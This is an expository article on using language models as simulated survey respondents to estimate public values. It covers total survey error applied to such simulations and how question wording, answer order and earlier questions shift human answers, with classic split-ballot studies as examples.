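# Wording, order and framing effects when language models are used to measure public values

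## How language models are used to measure what the public values

An opinion survey estimates what a population thinks by asking a sample of its members the same questions and counting their answers. In the last few years, researchers, companies and campaigns have begun to use language models for parts of this work. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some surveys use a model's answers in place of people's, while others still question people but use a model to conduct the interviews or write up the results.

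Model-based public value elicitation is any procedure in which a language model produces, collects or summarises answers that someone then reports as a public's values. Here, a question is about values when reasonable people with the same information would still disagree because they care about different things. Examples are whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke and what it should say to someone who asks about abortion. A pollster can check an election forecast against the result within weeks, but no full count exists to check an estimate of how many people think a chatbot should refuse the joke. An error in that estimate can therefore go unnoticed permanently, including an error caused by how the question was asked.

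### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model instructed to answer a survey question as a described person would. The description, called the persona, can include age, region, party, values or anything else the researcher chooses. Many people in the field call using simulated respondents "silicon sampling", a name that comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which used OpenAI's GPT-3.

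The researchers built personas from participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters that records each person's race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance, among other things. They turned each participant's records into a short first-person backstory ending in an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", for GPT-3 to complete. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to each candidate's name, rather than having it generate one, and added together variants like "Donald" and "donald". If the Republican's probability was above 0.50, they counted that persona as a Republican vote. The share of personas counted this way was their estimate of the Republican vote share.

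The reason for borrowing backstories from a survey is easiest to see in a formula. Write V for the vote and B for the backstory. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B.

Without survey data, a model supplies both P(B), the share of people of each kind, and P(V | B), the chance that a person of a given kind votes a given way. Its P(B) reflects the people who write on the internet, who don't represent the electorate. Argyle and colleagues instead took P(B) from the American National Election Studies (ANES), so the model had to supply only P(V | B). They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely a model's patterns of ideas and attitudes match those of real groups.

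The formula has no symbol for the question, but a language model's probabilities depend on all the text before the answer. The factor is therefore really P(V | B, Q), where Q is the wording, the answer options, their order and any earlier questions. Q hardly matters for a vote, since there are two names and everybody knows what voting is, but it matters much more for a value question. In a later study in the same paper, the researchers had to write an interview-style script, with eleven of a person's real answers followed by a twelfth question for the model, to get GPT-3 to pick from a list of options at all.

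"Out of One, Many" proposes using silicon samples (survey respondents simulated by a language model) to pilot different question wordings before paying for human respondents. This could save money, since running the model for the paper's first study cost $29. But it assumes that a model's answers shift with the wording as people's answers do. The paper's three studies compared people and the model on word lists, votes and correlations, but not on different wordings of the same question.

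### Simulated deliberation

People often change their minds after hearing the facts and arguing with each other. Some governments therefore convene mini-publics, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. A simulated deliberation copies this process with software. Several simulated respondents discuss an issue, and the researcher records their opinions before and after.

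*A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023), a post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, set out the fullest early plan for using the idea to settle questions of value. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, was worried that technology companies were deciding such questions mostly on their own. The plan has four steps.

1. Hire people to pick out chatbot conversations that raise a contested question of value, such as grey areas in the company's content policy.
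2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on those questions, and record everything. An AI assistant writes a briefing, as neutral as possible, and answers factual queries. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views, because people with the same demographic profile often disagree.
3. Train a language model on the recordings so that, given one of these self-descriptions, it imitates how that person deliberates.
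4. For a new question, run many copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them debate, and combine the results into an answer.

The process takes a question and a set of backgrounds and produces a transcript and a decision. Leike listed three ways to combine the participants' views: debate until they reach a compromise, an ordinary or ranked vote, and quadratic voting, which lets a minority put more weight on the issues it cares about most.

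Leike proposes simulating mini-publics because a chatbot meets millions of small questions of value, and a reasonably representative mini-public of real people costs, by Leike's figure, hundreds of thousands of dollars. The post imagines a button beside each ChatGPT reply that would let a user object and start a simulated mini-public on whether the reply was appropriate. Leike means this as a cheap approximation to democratic procedures, not a substitute for them, and wants people involved in any important decision. The post also concedes that the result depends heavily on how opinions are combined, and that no person can be held responsible when a decision turns out badly. To check robustness, it suggests running the deliberation again with different participants or a different voting rule, but it does not list rewording the question or the briefing as a check.

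### Mediated elicitation

In mediated elicitation, real people give their views, and a model asks the questions or writes the summary statements. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, describes a telephone demonstration of a model interviewer built by the British opinion research company Prime Radiant. A synthetic voice with an English accent, introduced as Charlotte, asks how the person feels about AI imagery, reacts to the reply and fits the next question to it. The resulting transcript is usually far longer than the answers people type into a web form. Fintan Smith, a co-founder of the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, told Key that such interviewers can triple the richness of the text. A conventional poll gives everybody the same wording, but a model interviewer composes follow-up questions as it goes, so two people who hold the same opinion may have answered different questions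 about it.

In the other kind, participants write their opinions on an issue, a model drafts a statement meant to capture what they have in common, and the participants rate the draft or ask for changes. The organiser reports the final statement and how many people endorsed it. Real people endorse the statement, but a model chose its wording.

### Who uses these methods, and why

AI developers have their own reason to measure public values, because they have to decide how their chatbots behave. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a written list of principles. In its Collective Constitutional AI project, it asked members of the public to help write such a list, citing "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values."

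Pollsters face practical pressure to use language models because fewer people answer surveys than a generation ago, and finding those who will is slow. Pew Research Center, a well-known American polling organisation, draws home addresses at random, writes to them by post and lets people reply by web or telephone. Courtney Kennedy, who runs its methods work, explains in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* why all this makes a poll expensive. A simulated sample needs no postage and takes up no respondent's time. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, names Ipsos, Toluna and Qualtrics among the companies that now market synthetic personas or panels, and according to Key, YouGov bought a synthetic-research firm, Yabble, in 2024.

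Campaigns want speed and detail. Prime Radiant told Key that it was preparing tools for a British mayoral election that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. Aaru, a New York start-up valued at over a billion dollars, advertises that its simulations help to select candidates for office. By August 2026 Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, was introducing podcast listeners to focus groups with hundreds or thousands of artificial members. Some people in the trade have doubts. Greenwood (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, accepts that synthetic respondents may offer some useful predictions but argues that they are fundamentally different from humans. Governments have been more hesitant than campaigns. Jon Nash of Prime Radiant said there was "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work, although the Spectator had reported that a Downing Street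 chief of staff was experimenting with synthetic voters.

Simulated figures have already appeared in the news. In March 2026 the American outlet Axios cited a statistic that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The statistic came from an Aaru simulation, but Axios did not at first label it as simulated.

Pew will not publish estimates of this kind. It has tested them, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they did a poor job of estimating the public mood. Kennedy would still object if they were more accurate, because for Kennedy the point of a poll is to ask real people. The broadest statement from the profession is *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research* (Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), an essay in *Nature* by nine survey researchers. They see a genuine risk that synthetic respondents could displace human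 ones and make surveys obsolete. They also note that survey research has a long history of absorbing new technologies, though this change is unusually fast and affects every stage of a survey. They argue from experience and present no new data. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI*, a 2026 preprint, is more pessimistic and warns that the new tools can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it.

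### From a question to a percentage

Suppose a company wants to publish the share of British adults who think its chatbot should refuse to write jokes about religion, and uses simulated respondents to estimate it. Someone has to make at least eight choices to produce that figure.

The company first chooses an issue on which to consult the public, in this case jokes rather than, say, medical advice or what the chatbot does with people's data. Someone then writes the question, which could be "Should the chatbot refuse to write jokes that mock a religion?" or "Should the chatbot be free to joke about religion?" The answer options might be yes and no, or a five-point scale, with or without "don't know". The options have to appear in some order, as do the questions, if there are several, and any background text that the model reads before them.

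The company next decides how to describe each simulated adult, or persona. It can give only age and gender, or add income, ethnicity, politics and religion, and it needs data on how many of each kind to create. It then picks a model, a version of that model, and the settings. The best-known setting is temperature, which controls how often the model departs from the most likely next word. Near zero, a persona gives almost the same answer every time, and at higher values the answers vary. With newer models, the user can also set how much reasoning precedes an answer. The company must also decide whether to send the whole questionnaire at once or each question separately.

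Cummins combined nine models, two or four settings per model for temperature or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of batching the questions, which gave 252 ways to produce one simulated sample. Cummins did not vary the wording of the questions.

The last choice, how to aggregate the model's output, can determine whether the company reports a majority or a minority. Suppose that the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.55 for 600 of 1,000 personas and 0.10 for the other 400. If the company scores each persona by its likelier answer, as Argyle and colleagues did with votes, it reports that 60% want the chatbot to refuse. If it averages the same probabilities, it reports 37%. The company could also skip the personas and ask the model, in a single request, to describe how British adults would divide. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions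 They Can Describe* (2026) treats this as a separate method from collecting many single answers and counting them. Readers of the published figure will rarely learn which method the company used.

### The vocabulary of question effects

Survey researchers have names for the ways in which a question can move its own answer, and the names carry over to models.

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by a change in the words of a question on the same issue. For example, Americans are more likely to support "military action" in Iran than a "war" there, according to Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Can Help Fix Polling*. An option-order effect comes from the order of the answer options. More people might choose "refuse" when it is listed first than when it is listed last. A question-order effect comes from the questions asked earlier. Someone who has just answered three questions about religious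 hatred may then judge a joke more harshly.

Equivalence frames describe the same choice in logically equivalent ways. For example, a question might say that a treatment for 600 patients will save 200 of them, or that it will leave 400 to die. Since the facts are the same, a person with settled views should answer both versions alike. An emphasis frame highlights one consideration. A question about an extremist group's rally, for instance, might open with free speech or with public safety. These openings raise different considerations, so a person who answers them differently has not necessarily made a mistake.

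Researchers measure these effects with a split ballot, an experiment in which randomly chosen halves of a sample receive different versions of a question. One version might say "military action" and the other "war". Random assignment makes the halves alike in everything else, apart from sampling error, so researchers can attribute a gap larger than that error to the wording. Pollsters split the sample because a person who has just answered one version will remember it when answering the other. A simulated respondent has no memory of the first version if each version goes to the model in a fresh request, so a researcher can put both to the same persona, as many times as the budget allows.

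## Total survey error applied to simulated respondents

A split ballot measures the error that comes from question wording. It can't show how large that error is compared with others, such as those from questioning the wrong people or misrecording their answers. Survey statisticians cover all these errors under total survey error, the full difference between a survey estimate and the quantity the survey sets out to measure, and break it down by source. Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg's 2010 review of its history is still the usual reference. The American Association for Public Opinion Research also uses the framework to assess AI in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*.

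### Representation, measurement, bias and variance

A textbook chapter, Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, reduces the account to a sum of representation errors and measurement errors.

Representation errors concern who answers. If a pollster puts the question about religious jokes to real British adults, the list of addresses may leave out people in hostels (coverage error). The random sample drawn from the list may happen to contain too many churchgoers (sampling error). Busy people may not reply (nonresponse error), and the weights the pollster applies to make up for their missing answers may be wrong (adjustment error).

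The other branch concerns errors in the answers. The question may not capture the concept the pollster had in mind, which is a failure of validity. A respondent may misread the question, give a polite answer or lean towards whichever side the wording favours. These are measurement errors in the strict sense, which arise between the question asked and the answer recorded, and they include wording effects. Someone may also code the answer wrongly, which is a processing error.

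Any of these errors can contain bias and variance. Bias pushes the estimate in the same direction every time somebody repeats the survey, while variance is the scatter from one repetition to the next. Statisticians combine them in the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The square root of the mean squared error, or root error, is in percentage points. If a random sample of 1,000 people splits evenly, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the pollster reports a margin of about 3 points either way. If the people who refused to take part would have moved the result by 4 points, the root error is √(16 + 2.5) = 4.3 points, but the reported margin is still about 3. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* therefore proposes that pollsters publish a "total margin of error" derived from the mean squared error.

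Total error in real polls can also be larger than the reported margin of error. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a study of election polls from 1998 to 2014 by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, which found that total error was about twice what the reported margins implied. The post also includes Raphael Nishimura's objection that the factor of two doesn't generalise. Small, carefully drawn random samples tend to have less total error than very large samples of volunteers, even though they report wider margins.

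The reason is in a formula that *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applies to surveys of American adults:

total error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ is how much answers vary between people. ρ is the correlation between whether a person's answer is recorded and what that answer is. In a perfect random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance. Suppose ρ is only 0.005 in a country of 50 million adults who split evenly on a question (σ = 50 points). A survey of 100,000 of them would then be wrong by 0.005 × 22.3 × 50, or about 5.6 points. This kind of error led very large vaccination surveys to report higher rates than the official figures.

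### Which errors are largest when people answer

Researchers have usually studied each source of survey error separately and measured it differently, so they couldn't tell whether ten points more nonresponse was worse than ten points more misreporting. In *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026) put the sources on a common scale. They studied eighteen variables on income and receipt of benefits from the Current Population Survey supplement used for official US income and poverty statistics. They linked the answers to administrative records covering more than two decades and compared what each household reported with what it received.

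For nearly half of the variables, the bias exceeded 40 percent. The largest source of bias was measurement error, specifically people who had received a benefit and didn't report it. Yet the profession treats response rates as the main indicator of quality and studies nonresponse more than any other error. Meyer and colleagues point out that a response rate shows only how common a problem is. The bias also depends on the size of the error in each affected case, and if people drop out at random, a falling response rate adds no bias. *An Empirical Total Survey Error Decomposition Using Data Combination*, an earlier paper by Meyer and Mittag, compared three household surveys with payment records for two benefit programmes in New York State and also found measurement error to be by far the largest source.

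*Why Are Surveys Struggling to Estimate Vote Shares*, a 2026 study of the ANES voter survey, uses the same framework to examine why surveys underestimated Donald Trump's support in 2020. It finds non-ignorable nonresponse bias, meaning that people who didn't take part differed from those who did, even after the usual adjustments. So no single source of error is the largest in every survey. People forget or hide benefits they receive, but they mostly know whom they voted for, so who responds matters more when estimating vote shares.

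Neither study covers values, and a study like the first one can't, because no government office records what people really think. But one of the first study's findings bears on simulation. When a household doesn't answer, statisticians fill the gap with a value drawn from households that did. Those households underreported, so the filled-in values contain the same underreporting, and they are noisy as well. A simulated respondent's answer is also a filled-in value, because the model infers an absent person's answer from what other people have said and written. Errors in those people's answers can carry over.

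### Where error enters a simulation

*TED-On* (2019) adapted the total survey error framework to the traces that people leave on online platforms. In September 2026, *Total simulated survey error*, by Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, adapted it to language models. According to the summary in *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), this version follows a simulation through its life cycle and assigns error to the stages of its design. Sen and colleagues tried it on vote choice in the 2024 ANES. Of the design decisions they examined, whether the persona included attitudes such as party identification and ideology had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance.

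That is plausible for a vote, since party identification nearly determines how Americans vote. But more detail does not always help. Attitudes recorded from real people had improved the simulated vote, whereas *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that attitudes written by a model made it worse. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and then voted as them, and the simulated electorate moved further left as the personas contained more of the model's own material. With the most invented material, every state voted Democratic. Other models given the same personas showed the same tendency.

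Simulated respondents can give misleading answers about values even when they are built from real people's attitudes. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from 31 recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. They put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini and compared the results with each participant's own answers. Among people, the attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. On the same scale, the personas accounted for 62% in Gemini and 47% in GPT-5-mini. The models relied most on the person's stated values, especially the value closest in meaning to the question. For example, a simulated person who values tradition is less likely than a real one to say that children needn't be obedient. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination and compare the model to a judge working from a few cues. Florès runs a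 company that sells synthetic samples, and the finding reflects poorly on that product.

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that, after defining a persona, a researcher must also choose the question wording, the response options, the model's settings, the instructions, the language, the method for extracting an answer from the output and the treatment of refusals. Most of these choices have counterparts in human surveys, where an interviewer reads out instructions and a clerk codes spoken answers, but changing the clerk does not change the human respondent.

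The method used to collect a simulated respondent's answer can change that answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2026) compared eight methods of getting closed answers from a model, using ten openly available models, four surveys of political attitudes and 32 million simulated responses. The methods differed significantly in how well their results matched both individuals and subgroups. Methods that restrict the model to the permitted answers did best overall, and letting the model reason first didn't consistently help. The traditional total survey error framework would class this as processing error, which few people would think of as the source of the opinions themselves.

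Some errors in human surveys become smaller or enter at a different stage when respondents are simulated. Simulated respondents rarely fail to reply, for example. But if their personas come from a survey such as the ANES, the people who refused that survey have no simulated counterparts, so its nonresponse carries over into the simulation.

### Splitting the error in two

The stages show where an error might come from. To see how much of it belongs to the model and how much to the question, some notation helps. Let H(w) be the share of the real population that would choose an answer under wording w, if everybody were to answer. Let M(w) be the share in the simulation under the same wording, and let T be the target, the true figure that somebody wants to know. Then

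M(w) − T = [M(w) − H(w)] + [H(w) − T]

The identity holds for any numbers, because H(w) cancels. The first bracket is the difference between the model's answers and those of people who read the same wording. The second is the error that people's answers to that wording would contain even in a perfect census.

In an invented example, 62% of people agree that the chatbot should "refuse to write jokes that mock a religion", but 48% favour refusal when the wording mentions the freedom to joke. The simulation gives 81% for the first wording and 44% for the second. The true share in favour of refusal is 55%.

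| | People, H | Model, M | M − H | H − T | Total error, M − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 62 | 81 | +19 | +7 | +26 |
| Second wording | 48 | 44 | −4 | −7 | −11 |

Under the first wording, the simulation is 26 points too high. Model error accounts for 19 of those points, and the wording's effect on people accounts for the other 7. Under the second wording, both errors are negative, and the simulation is 11 points too low. Two companies using the same model and personas could report an overwhelming majority for refusal or a clear minority, depending on the wording.

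The change in wording shifts people's answers by 14 points and the model's by 37. The excess sensitivity is the model's wording effect minus the human wording effect for the same pair of wordings, which here is 23 points. It also equals the difference between the two entries in the M − H column, 19 − (−4). A model can be wrong without excess sensitivity, for instance if its result is 10 points above the human one under both wordings. It can also be sensitive to wording without any excess, in which case it accurately reproduces the human wording effect.

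A researcher who checks a simulation against a human survey with the same wording estimates only the first bracket. Even if that bracket were zero, the company would still be 7 points off. Checking only against T can also mislead, because the brackets can have opposite signs and cancel. If the model had given 55% under the first wording, its total error would have been zero, the sum of −7 and +7, but the errors might not cancel on the next question.

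H(w) isn't directly observable either. Researchers only have a sample of people, with its own coverage, nonresponse and processing errors. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* therefore treats the population, the observed survey and the simulation as three separate things. Part of the gap between a simulation and a poll may come from errors in the poll.

Some errors cancel when a researcher estimates a difference between groups instead of a value for each group. *Wrong Together* (2026) distinguishes a level, such as the share of Britons who want the chatbot to refuse, from a contrast, such as the difference between Britain and France. If the model overshoots by 19 points in both countries, the contrast is still correct even though both levels are wrong. But only the part of the error that is the same in both countries cancels. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto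 (2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada and found that they compressed the differences between social groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. *Wrong Together* also warns against using agreement among models as a check, since several models can share the same error.

### Why more simulated respondents do not help

Simulated respondents are cheap, so the natural remedy for a doubtful result is to create more of them. The algebra shows what this buys. Suppose a researcher picks k wordings at random from the wording set, the versions of a question that informed people on all sides would accept as fair, and collects n simulated answers in all, divided equally among them. The estimate is then

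T + B + (average of k wording deviations) + (average of n individual deviations)

B is the bias that remains when one averages over every wording in the set. Each wording also has its own deviation from that average, with standard deviation s, and each answer has its own deviation, with variance v. If these deviations are independent and average zero, the cross terms vanish when we square the error and take its expected value, which leaves

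mean squared error = B² + s²/k + v/n

Suppose B is 5 points and s is 6. For a yes-or-no question with an even split, v is 50², or 2,500. With one wording and 10,000 answers, the mean squared error is 25 + 36 + 0.25 = 61.25, and the root error is 7.8 points. With 100,000 answers, the last term falls to 0.025, but the root error is still 7.8 points. Spreading the original 10,000 answers over nine wordings cuts the middle term from 36 to 4 and the root error to 5.4 points. Adding more wordings or answers can't bring the root error below 5 points, the size of B.

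The usual margin of error accounts only for v/n. For 10,000 answers it is about one point, compared with a root error of nearly eight, so a larger simulated sample mostly adds false confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) turns simulated answers into a range meant to contain the human figure, and shows that too many simulated answers make the range so narrow that it often misses. Its method tunes the number of answers and will use fewer to avoid this.

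Even v/n is too low, because n answers from a model are seldom independent. Personas with only a few demographic facts recur many times in a large panel. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) calculates the effect for panels of 500. If all 500 answers were independent, the average error from chance alone would be 1.8 points for an evenly split option. But some panels contained only 120, 68 or 57 distinct prompts, and at those sample sizes the average error would be 3.7, 4.8 or 5.3 points. Asking the same persona again doesn't make up the difference. When Suchecki and Florès re-ran GPT-5-mini, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that the same attributes leave unexplained among real people.

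Low variance can be mistaken for quality. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research network's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three human samples. The synthetic samples became surprisingly consistent from one wave to the next, but they did not become equally good at reproducing human answers. Running a product twice would therefore not show a buyer whether it reproduces those answers.

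*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) converts a simulator's mean squared error into an equivalent number of human respondents. In the invented example, an unlimited supply of simulated answers to one wording has a mean squared error of 61. A random sample of n people has a sampling variance of 2,500/n, which is about 61 when n is 41. The simulated answers are therefore equivalent to about 41 human respondents, or somewhat more if we count the fact that people's answers also shift with the wording. Adding more models helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

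### How large the error is in tests

The values of B and s above are invented, but in September 2026 Pew tested whether synthetic surveys could duplicate the results of its high-quality opinion polls. The simulated respondents were digital twins, each built from a profile of a person. Smith reports that they performed poorly overall, with especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study, Smith (2026) adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. This is the effect of over-determination on published percentages, since a 70% majority can become nearly 100% if every simulated member of a group gives the group's typical answer.

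Ratto's comparison is harsher because it compares the models with a rule that needs no language model. The rule gives every group the average answer of the whole survey. It ignores all differences between young and old or rich and poor, yet it was more accurate than the models' group-by-group answers. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

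Suchecki and Florès found that the error also varies widely between questions. On average, Gemini's answers differed from people's by 0.44 human standard deviations, and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50. GPT-5-mini was almost exactly right about how satisfied Europeans are with their lives, but was off by more than one standard deviation on whether they think most people are fair. So a correction learned on one question can't simply be applied to another, and B for a new question is unknown until people have answered it.

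### Measurement or forecast

All of this assumes that T exists. Ben Recht asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) says a forecast predicts a quantity that doesn't exist yet, such as a candidate's vote count. A measurement has to refer to something that exists now and has a size.

If we treat an election poll as a forecast, T is unambiguously the election result, and anyone can calculate M − T once the votes are counted. The forecaster doesn't need to know H(w) or even to survey anyone. Economic growth and presidential approval are acceptable inputs if they predict well, and so is a language model. Recht thinks language models are excellent at prediction, though he is otherwise baffled by the enthusiasm for simulated respondents.

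Elections give mixed evidence on this. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with averages of ordinary polls in 14 races. The synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, against 6.4 for the polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in that outcome. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated the 2024 presidential election state by state with two models. GPT-4o-mini called 46 of the 51 contests correctly (counting the District of Columbia as a state), with a root-mean-square error of 3.8 points in the Democratic share. A model built specially for simulating decisions called 47 correctly, but its error was more than twice as large, at 9.4 points, so counting correct calls would favour the less accurate model. GPT-4o-mini overestimated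 Kamala Harris's share by 2.3 points on average, and the specialised model by 3.7. Subtracting the square of each average from the square of the total error implies that the errors had a standard deviation across states of about 3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 8.7 for the specialised model.

Unlike a forecast of a vote, a percentage about values can't be checked against an election result. A company that reports that 60% of British adults want its chatbot to refuse jokes about religion could still call its figure a forecast of how people would have answered that question. T is then H(w) by definition, and the second bracket is zero. Most tests of simulated respondents, including Pew's and Ratto's, compare them with human answers to the same question. Predicting those answers is legitimate, but anyone who reads "60% want the chatbot to refuse" will take it as a fact about the public rather than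 about one sentence that the company wrote. The human answers are also open to doubt. Recht liked Pew's study but asked whether we should trust the answers from its online panel.

The measurement reading requires a definition of T. T could be the average human answer over the whole wording set; the 55% in the invented example is the midpoint of 62% and 48%. It could also be what people would say after hearing the arguments and thinking it over. These can differ, and choosing between them is partly a question of values. If people have no settled view before they are asked, there may be no single T, in which case the second bracket has no definite size.

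Excess sensitivity avoids this difficulty because it compares two human percentages with two simulated ones, without using T. Even someone who doubts that the public has a true opinion about religious jokes can observe that a change in wording shifts the human percentage by 14 points and the simulated one by 37.

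## Why wording changes human answers

To calculate a model's excess sensitivity, a researcher needs the human wording effect. Survey researchers have measured wording effects since about 1940. Some rewordings shift human answers by 40 or 50 percentage points and others don't shift them, so no single number can serve as the human benchmark. The reasons for the shifts also matter, because they bear on whether the public has a true opinion that a survey could fail to measure.

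### Four steps to an answer

Most explanations start with how a person answers a question. In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divided this process into four steps. The respondent works out what the question means (comprehension), recalls relevant facts and feelings (retrieval), combines them into a view (judgment) and matches that view to one of the answers offered (response).

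A change of wording can alter any of the steps a person takes to answer a question. Someone who hears "Should the chatbot refuse to write jokes that mock a religion?" has to decide whether a gentle joke about vicars counts as mocking. They may then remember a cruel joke, a good one, or a news story about a blasphemy trial. They have to weigh whatever they remember, then say yes or no even if they think it depends on the joke.

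Few people take all four steps carefully for every question in a long interview. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) uses the term "satisficing" for going through the steps half-heartedly, looking mainly for reasons to accept an option and stopping at the first acceptable one.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

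The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. In a 1985 split ballot, 19.3% of those who heard one of these problems called "welfare" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 64.7% of those who heard it called "assistance to the poor". Tom Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, compared these figures with surveys by other organisations going back to 1968 and found an average gap of 39 points.

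Tom Smith found that racial attitudes predicted answers about welfare and answers about the poor equally well, which counts against the popular explanation that Americans hear "welfare" as a code word for race. People who thought their taxes too high, however, tended to be less keen on welfare spending but slightly keener on spending for the poor. "Welfare" seems to remind people of waste and cheating, while "the poor" reminds them of people in need. In the four-step scheme this is an effect on retrieval, and probably on comprehension as well, since "welfare" names a government programme and "the poor" names the people it is for.

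The survey varied many labels besides the one on welfare. Rasinski (1988) analysed three years of these split ballots in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*. Five issues showed a wording effect in every year, and their 1986 figures are below.

| Wording with more support | Says too little is spent | Wording with less support | Says too little is spent | Gap in points |
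|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | 62.8% | Welfare | 23.1% | 39.7 |
| Solving the problems of big cities | 48.2% | Assistance to big cities | 17.7% | 30.5 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | 66.8% | Law enforcement | 52.9% | 13.9 |
| Improving the conditions of Blacks | 36.5% | Assistance to Blacks | 27.8% | 8.7 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | 60.7% | Drug rehabilitation | 56.3% | 4.4 |

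This ranking would have been hard to guess in advance. Calling spending "assistance" made it more popular when it was for the poor but less popular when it was for cities. New labels for defence and foreign aid made no consistent difference. The gap for drug addiction shrank from 15 points in 1984 to about 4 in 1986, although the wordings were the same. A wording effect in humans therefore depends on when it is measured as well as on the two wordings, and a researcher who tests a current model against a gap from the 1980s may mistake a change in the public for an error in the model. The gap for welfare has at least lasted. The survey still included both versions in 2010, and the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* takes the divide as its starting point.

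The 40-point difference may not be an error. Someone can consistently want to help the poor and think that the existing welfare programme does it badly. Tom Smith warned that a politician who saw only the "welfare" figure might conclude that the public would accept cuts, while officials who saw only the other figure might think their programmes were popular. Before averaging over two wordings, a researcher has to decide whether they are about the same thing, and can't determine that from the percentages.

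### Forbidding and not allowing

The verbs "forbid" and "allow" look like a cleaner test, since not allowing something and forbidding it have the same practical effect. Donald Rugg compared them in a study published in 1941. Some Americans heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and others heard it with "forbid" in place of "allow". According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same asymmetry when they repeated the experiment in the 1970s.

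Rugg thought that "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). If so, the effect arises at retrieval, because the word brings another consideration to mind. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) asked whether it might arise at the response step instead. People would then consult the same attitude for both questions, but because "forbid" sounds drastic, they would need to be more hostile to the speeches before saying yes to it. Chessa and Holleman later also suggested that "forbid" sets a higher threshold. If this explanation is right and everybody has a fixed attitude, Rugg's figures imply that 25% of people would allow the speeches, 54% would forbid them, and the remaining 21% would say no to both questions because they have only mild objections, which neither question lets them express.

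The threshold can't fully explain the difference between "forbid" and "allow", because the verb also affects how people think about the question. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments by researchers in Poland, in which 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified crops, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Some considered whether to forbid the thing and others whether to allow it. Those in the "forbid" groups judged the arguments on the two sides more evenly and moved further from their initial view.

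Governments also have to choose between verbs such as "ban" and "allow" when they write referendum questions. In 2009 the Swiss voted on whether to ban new minarets, but the ballot could as easily have asked whether to allow them. Some countries have an official body test the wording of a referendum question before the vote.

### Earlier questions and competing arguments

A classic question-order effect dates from 1948, when Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, just over a third said yes. When it followed a question about whether Russia should let in American reporters, nearly three quarters did. Most people had just claimed a right for their own side and felt they should grant it to the other, so the effect enters at judgment: the first question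 introduced a standard of fairness for answering the second. (Pairs of questions put in both orders often follow a numerical regularity known as the QQ equality, which researchers have also looked for in models.)

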